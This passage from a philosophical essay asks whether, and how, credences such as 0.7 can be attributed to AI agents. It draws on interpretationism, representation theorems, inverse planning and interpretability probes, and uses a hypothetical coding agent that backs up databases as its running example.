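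The argument is harder to make for a language model on its own. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They note that there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, although researchers have complete access to the models' internals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the idea that a language model, like a library, only passes on meanings people have already given to words. Cases where a model makes up a name for something new are hard to reconcile with this idea. If the model had beliefs and intentions, they could explain how the name gets its meaning. An interpretationist can accept this explanation without assuming that the model is conscious or intelligent, or that each belief corresponds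 to something inside it.

None of this establishes that an agent has a credence of 0.7. The residents of Smallville stored their beliefs as sentences, and someone could explain the party without attributing any probabilities to them. Inferring a number requires the further premise that 0.7 makes better sense of the agent's behaviour than 0.6, 0.8 or "fairly likely" would. This premise is often false. If an agent always picks whichever of two options it considers likelier, and does nothing else that depends on its confidence, every credence above one half in the chosen option makes equally good sense of its behaviour. On an interpretationist reading, the agent's credence is then no more definite than "above one half".

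### Thermostats and better explanations

The usual objection to the first premise is that it attributes beliefs to too many systems. A thermostat, for example, behaves as it would if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees and believed that the room was colder. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise the same worry about thermometers. The reply they attribute to interpretationists such as Dennett is that being interpretable is enough for belief only if beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. The rule "switch on the heating below 20 degrees" completely explains the thermostat's behaviour, so attributing a belief to it adds nothing to the explanation.

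The reply also provides a test for credences. If the coding agent makes a copy before every change, the rule "copy before changing" explains this as well as a credence of 0.7 does, and is simpler. The credence explains more if the same number also predicts what the agent will pay for a ticket, when it will ask for help, and how many resources a copy must use before the agent stops making one. Smolin and Wilder came close to running this test when they inferred a single credence from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the strongest models, which is better evidence for a credence than any single decision could be.

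It is less clear what "better" means. With enough computing power, an engineer could predict the coding agent exactly from its network, without mentioning beliefs. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation will often predict more accurately, but argues that it would be hard for people to follow, would leave out the agent's reasons, and would miss generalizations that hold for many systems. These are good reasons to use credences in explanations. But if the thermostat has no beliefs only because people can understand its mechanism, then whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how clever its interpreters are. A realist would reject that, though some interpretationists might accept it.

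Another objection is that belief requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief is partly a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. On this view, an AI agent that only behaved and reasoned in the right ways would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens visited Earth, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

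Chalmers has two ways of avoiding the dispute. One is to speak of generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. He is happy to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. The other is to speak of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* attributes to language models. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, but only as a stipulation about a new word. A critic therefore can't object that thermostats lack quasi-beliefs.

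An engineer could therefore report a quasi-credence of 0.7 without settling what belief is. The report would help predict the agent, but it wouldn't imply that anything inside the agent corresponded to the number. The engineer would also need to specify whose quasi-credence it was. Chalmers argues that what people talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than as the model itself. Since runs of the same model can reach different credences through reasoning, 0.7 may be accurate for only some conversations.

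### Credences read off preferences

Decision theorists also work back from choices to credences, as inverse planning does. They have proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, there are credences and utilities for which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. But this doesn't establish that the agent actually has those credences and utilities.

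Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem shows only that an agent chooses as if it had certain credences. Concluding that the agent actually has them requires a further assumption, which they call "Representation Accuracy". Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to think that probabilities constructed from preferences match the agent's degrees of belief.

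The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed how an agent's inferred credences could fail to match the degrees of belief it stores. Suppose an agent measures its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so that it stores a credence of 0.7 as 7.3. If it subtracts 1 and divides by 9 whenever it weighs its options, its preferences will be exactly those of an agent with credence 0.7. The conversion can also be more than a change of units. An agent could store the square of each probability, 0.49 for failure and 0.09 for success, and take square roots before choosing. Its stored degrees of belief wouldn't add up to 1, but nobody could tell this from its choices.

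Zynda's example also applies to inverse planning, even though inverse planning models what the agent sees and how it learns as well as what it prefers. The agent that stores squared probabilities could take their square roots, apply Bayes' rule, and square the results again. It would then fit the whole forward model, from perception to action. The interpreter assumes that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities and that the agent weighs outcomes by them, but the fit supports neither assumption.

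Modelling perception does help against the double with credence 0.1. Suppose both agents choose by a softmax with the rationality parameter β at 0.2, so each makes a copy in 73% of runs. Both then see a warning that appears 90% of the time before a change that will fail, and 30% of the time before one that will succeed. By Bayes' rule, the first agent's credence in failure rises from 0.7 to 0.875, and the double's rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Each is now more inclined to copy, but not by the same amount:

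| | Credence after the warning | Advantage of copying, in units of utility | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.875 | 6.75 | 79% |
| Double | 0.25 | 13.5 | 94% |

The double has become more confident that it is in the situation where everything matters seven times as much to it, so it makes fewer mistakes. About a hundred runs would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

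This gives inverse planning an advantage over methods that use only the agent's preferred option, since both agents prefer to copy before and after the warning. But the advantage depends on the softmax. If the double's β halved whenever it saw a warning, the two agents would be indistinguishable again. The interpreter has replaced Representation Accuracy with the assumption that the forward model correctly describes the agent's mistakes, and this assumption may be no easier to defend.

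Critics also object that an agent could have credences and no preferences. A system that didn't care about anything might still think that a database change would probably fail. A theorem about preferences can't assign it a credence. Inverse planning can, because the interpreter can start with a prior and work out what the system ought to believe given what it has read. But this inference relies entirely on the assumption that the system updates rationally, since nothing it does is evidence about its credences. Some philosophers conclude that degree of belief should be a primitive concept, not defined in terms of preferences or bets.

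### Using what is inside the agent

If behaviour underdetermines credences, an obvious response is to use other evidence as well. Chalmers calls his version of this approach propositional interpretability. It aims to explain an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a change will fail or wanting it to succeed. The evidence includes the network's weights, its activations (the activity in its units at a given moment), its history and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis allowed his interpreter to know every physical fact about Karl, which nobody could know about a person. Chalmers points out that engineers can know nearly all the corresponding computational facts about an AI system.

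Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's main attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. He expects the project to take decades. Such a log would contain the same things that inverse planning infers.

An interpreter could combine the two approaches by adding a factor to Bayes' rule. If m is a measurement of the agent's internal activity, a is its action, b its credences and d its desires,

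P(b, d | a, m) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(m | b, d) × P(b, d)

This assumes that the measurement and the action are independent once b and d are known. Suppose the engineer's behavioural evidence can't distinguish the agent with credence 0.7 from the double with credence 0.1, and the two start out equally probable. If a high reading is four times as likely for the agent with credence 0.7 as for the double, then a high reading raises that agent's probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

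P(m | b, d) is hard to know. One could estimate it by measuring the network while the agent considers events whose chances it has been told, such as drawing a red ball from a box where 70 of the 100 balls are red. If the activity for "this change will fail" is more like the activity for a known chance of 0.7 than the activity for a known chance of 0.1, that favours the first agent. The comparison doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it can reveal the double's credence despite its odd utilities. But it assumes that the network represents the chance of drawing a red ball and the chance of a database failure in the same way.

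Most existing methods measure something simpler. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could predict from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

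Chalmers uses two principles from philosophy to explain why the second step matters. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about, while on a use principle, what it represents depends on the behaviour it produces. A probe tests only whether the activity carries the information, and changing the activity tests whether it affects behaviour. BToM contains a version of both principles, so an internal state that satisfied both would be a good candidate for the credence that the program infers.

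Without the second step, a probe could easily mislead the engineer. A probe trained on past database changes might give a probability of 0.7 that the next change will fail, even though the agent, like Oesterheld's Bob, isn't using the information that supports that prediction.

Internal evidence could also show whether an agent read about a failed test without updating its beliefs, a possibility that BToM can't represent. If engineers had a reliable measure of the agent's credence that the code works, they could check whether it changed after the agent read the test result.

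### What internal evidence presupposes

A researcher who trains a probe must choose what to look for. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that results for Othello changed greatly when researchers looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of black and white. They also describe a probe for true and false statements that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. A similar probe might assign a probability of 0.7 to "the change will fail" and 0.6 to "the change will not fail", and an engineer would have no reason to call either number a credence.

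Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe can't distinguish believing something from accepting it. Accepting something means treating it as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. Suppose the agent is instructed to treat every change to a customer's database as likely to fail. A probe might find a state that represents failure as likely and influences what the agent does, although the agent doesn't expect the change to fail. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. The engineer would therefore have to check whether the agent acts as if failure were likely both on a customer's database and on a worthless copy. So internal evidence doesn't remove the need to observe behaviour in many situations.

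To train a probe, researchers also need to know the correct answer for each training example. They can check whether a square holds a black piece, but it's harder to find out what an agent wants. Chalmers accepts that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals or probabilities, the two things an inverse-planning program tries to infer.

Even a realist with evidence from inside the network must assume some rationality to decide which internal state is the belief. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a state doesn't count as a belief or a desire unless the system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. To find a credence inside a network, an engineer must therefore look for a state that affects action roughly as a credence should, and needs a forward model to recognize it.

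### A table that copies a planner

The three readings have completely different implications for a program that behaves exactly like the coding agent but doesn't plan. The program uses a table, made by running the agent on every possible sequence of inputs up to a certain length and recording what it did, or how often it did each thing. It looks up the current sequence and takes the recorded action, or chooses among actions at the recorded frequencies. For sequences of 100 yes-or-no observations, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows, so nobody could build it. The case is still a useful test because BToM would assign the program and the agent the same credence of 0.7.

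A behavioural dispositionalist has to accept BToM's inference, because the two systems would do the same things in every situation the table covers. A dispositionalist who also counts dispositions to reason and draw conclusions can reject it, since the table does neither.

The interpretationist's position is more awkward. A credence of 0.7 and a wish to keep the data would predict the table's actions well, and nobody could predict them by reading 10³⁰ rows. By the standard that excluded the thermostat, the table qualifies as a believer because its mechanism is too big for anyone to use in an explanation. An interpretationist could accept this, or argue that the table's actions are better explained by someone having copied them from a planner. Similarly, the answers on a chemistry exam sheet are correct because the person who worked them out knew chemistry, and we don't attribute that knowledge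 to the sheet. On this view, the credence belonged to the planner that produced the rows. But this explanation relies on the table's history, which an interpreter who sees only its behaviour doesn't know.

A realist will deny that the table has the credence, but needs to explain what is missing. The program keeps a record of its inputs. That record carries information about failed tests, and changing it changes what the program does, so it seems to satisfy both of Chalmers's principles. The difference is in how an engineer could change the credence and nothing else. In a planner that stores its credence in one place, the engineer could lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 without altering the agent's record of what it has read. The agent would then pay less for tickets, skip copies it would have made before, and ask for help less often. In the table, each of these decisions is in a different row. To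 change them all consistently, the engineer would have to know what a planner with credence 0.3 would do and rewrite the rows one by one.

An engineer who only wants to predict behaviour in situations the table covers can ignore this difference. It matters when the engineer wants to correct a mistaken credence or predict what the agent will do in a situation the table doesn't cover. A real network could be partly like each, with memorized responses to common commands and something closer to planning for unusual ones. The engineer could find out by changing the suspected credence and seeing which decisions change. If the highest price the agent will pay for a ticket drops from 0.7 to 0.3, but the agent keeps making copies exactly as before, the state the engineer changed controls how the agent bets, and the copying has some other cause.
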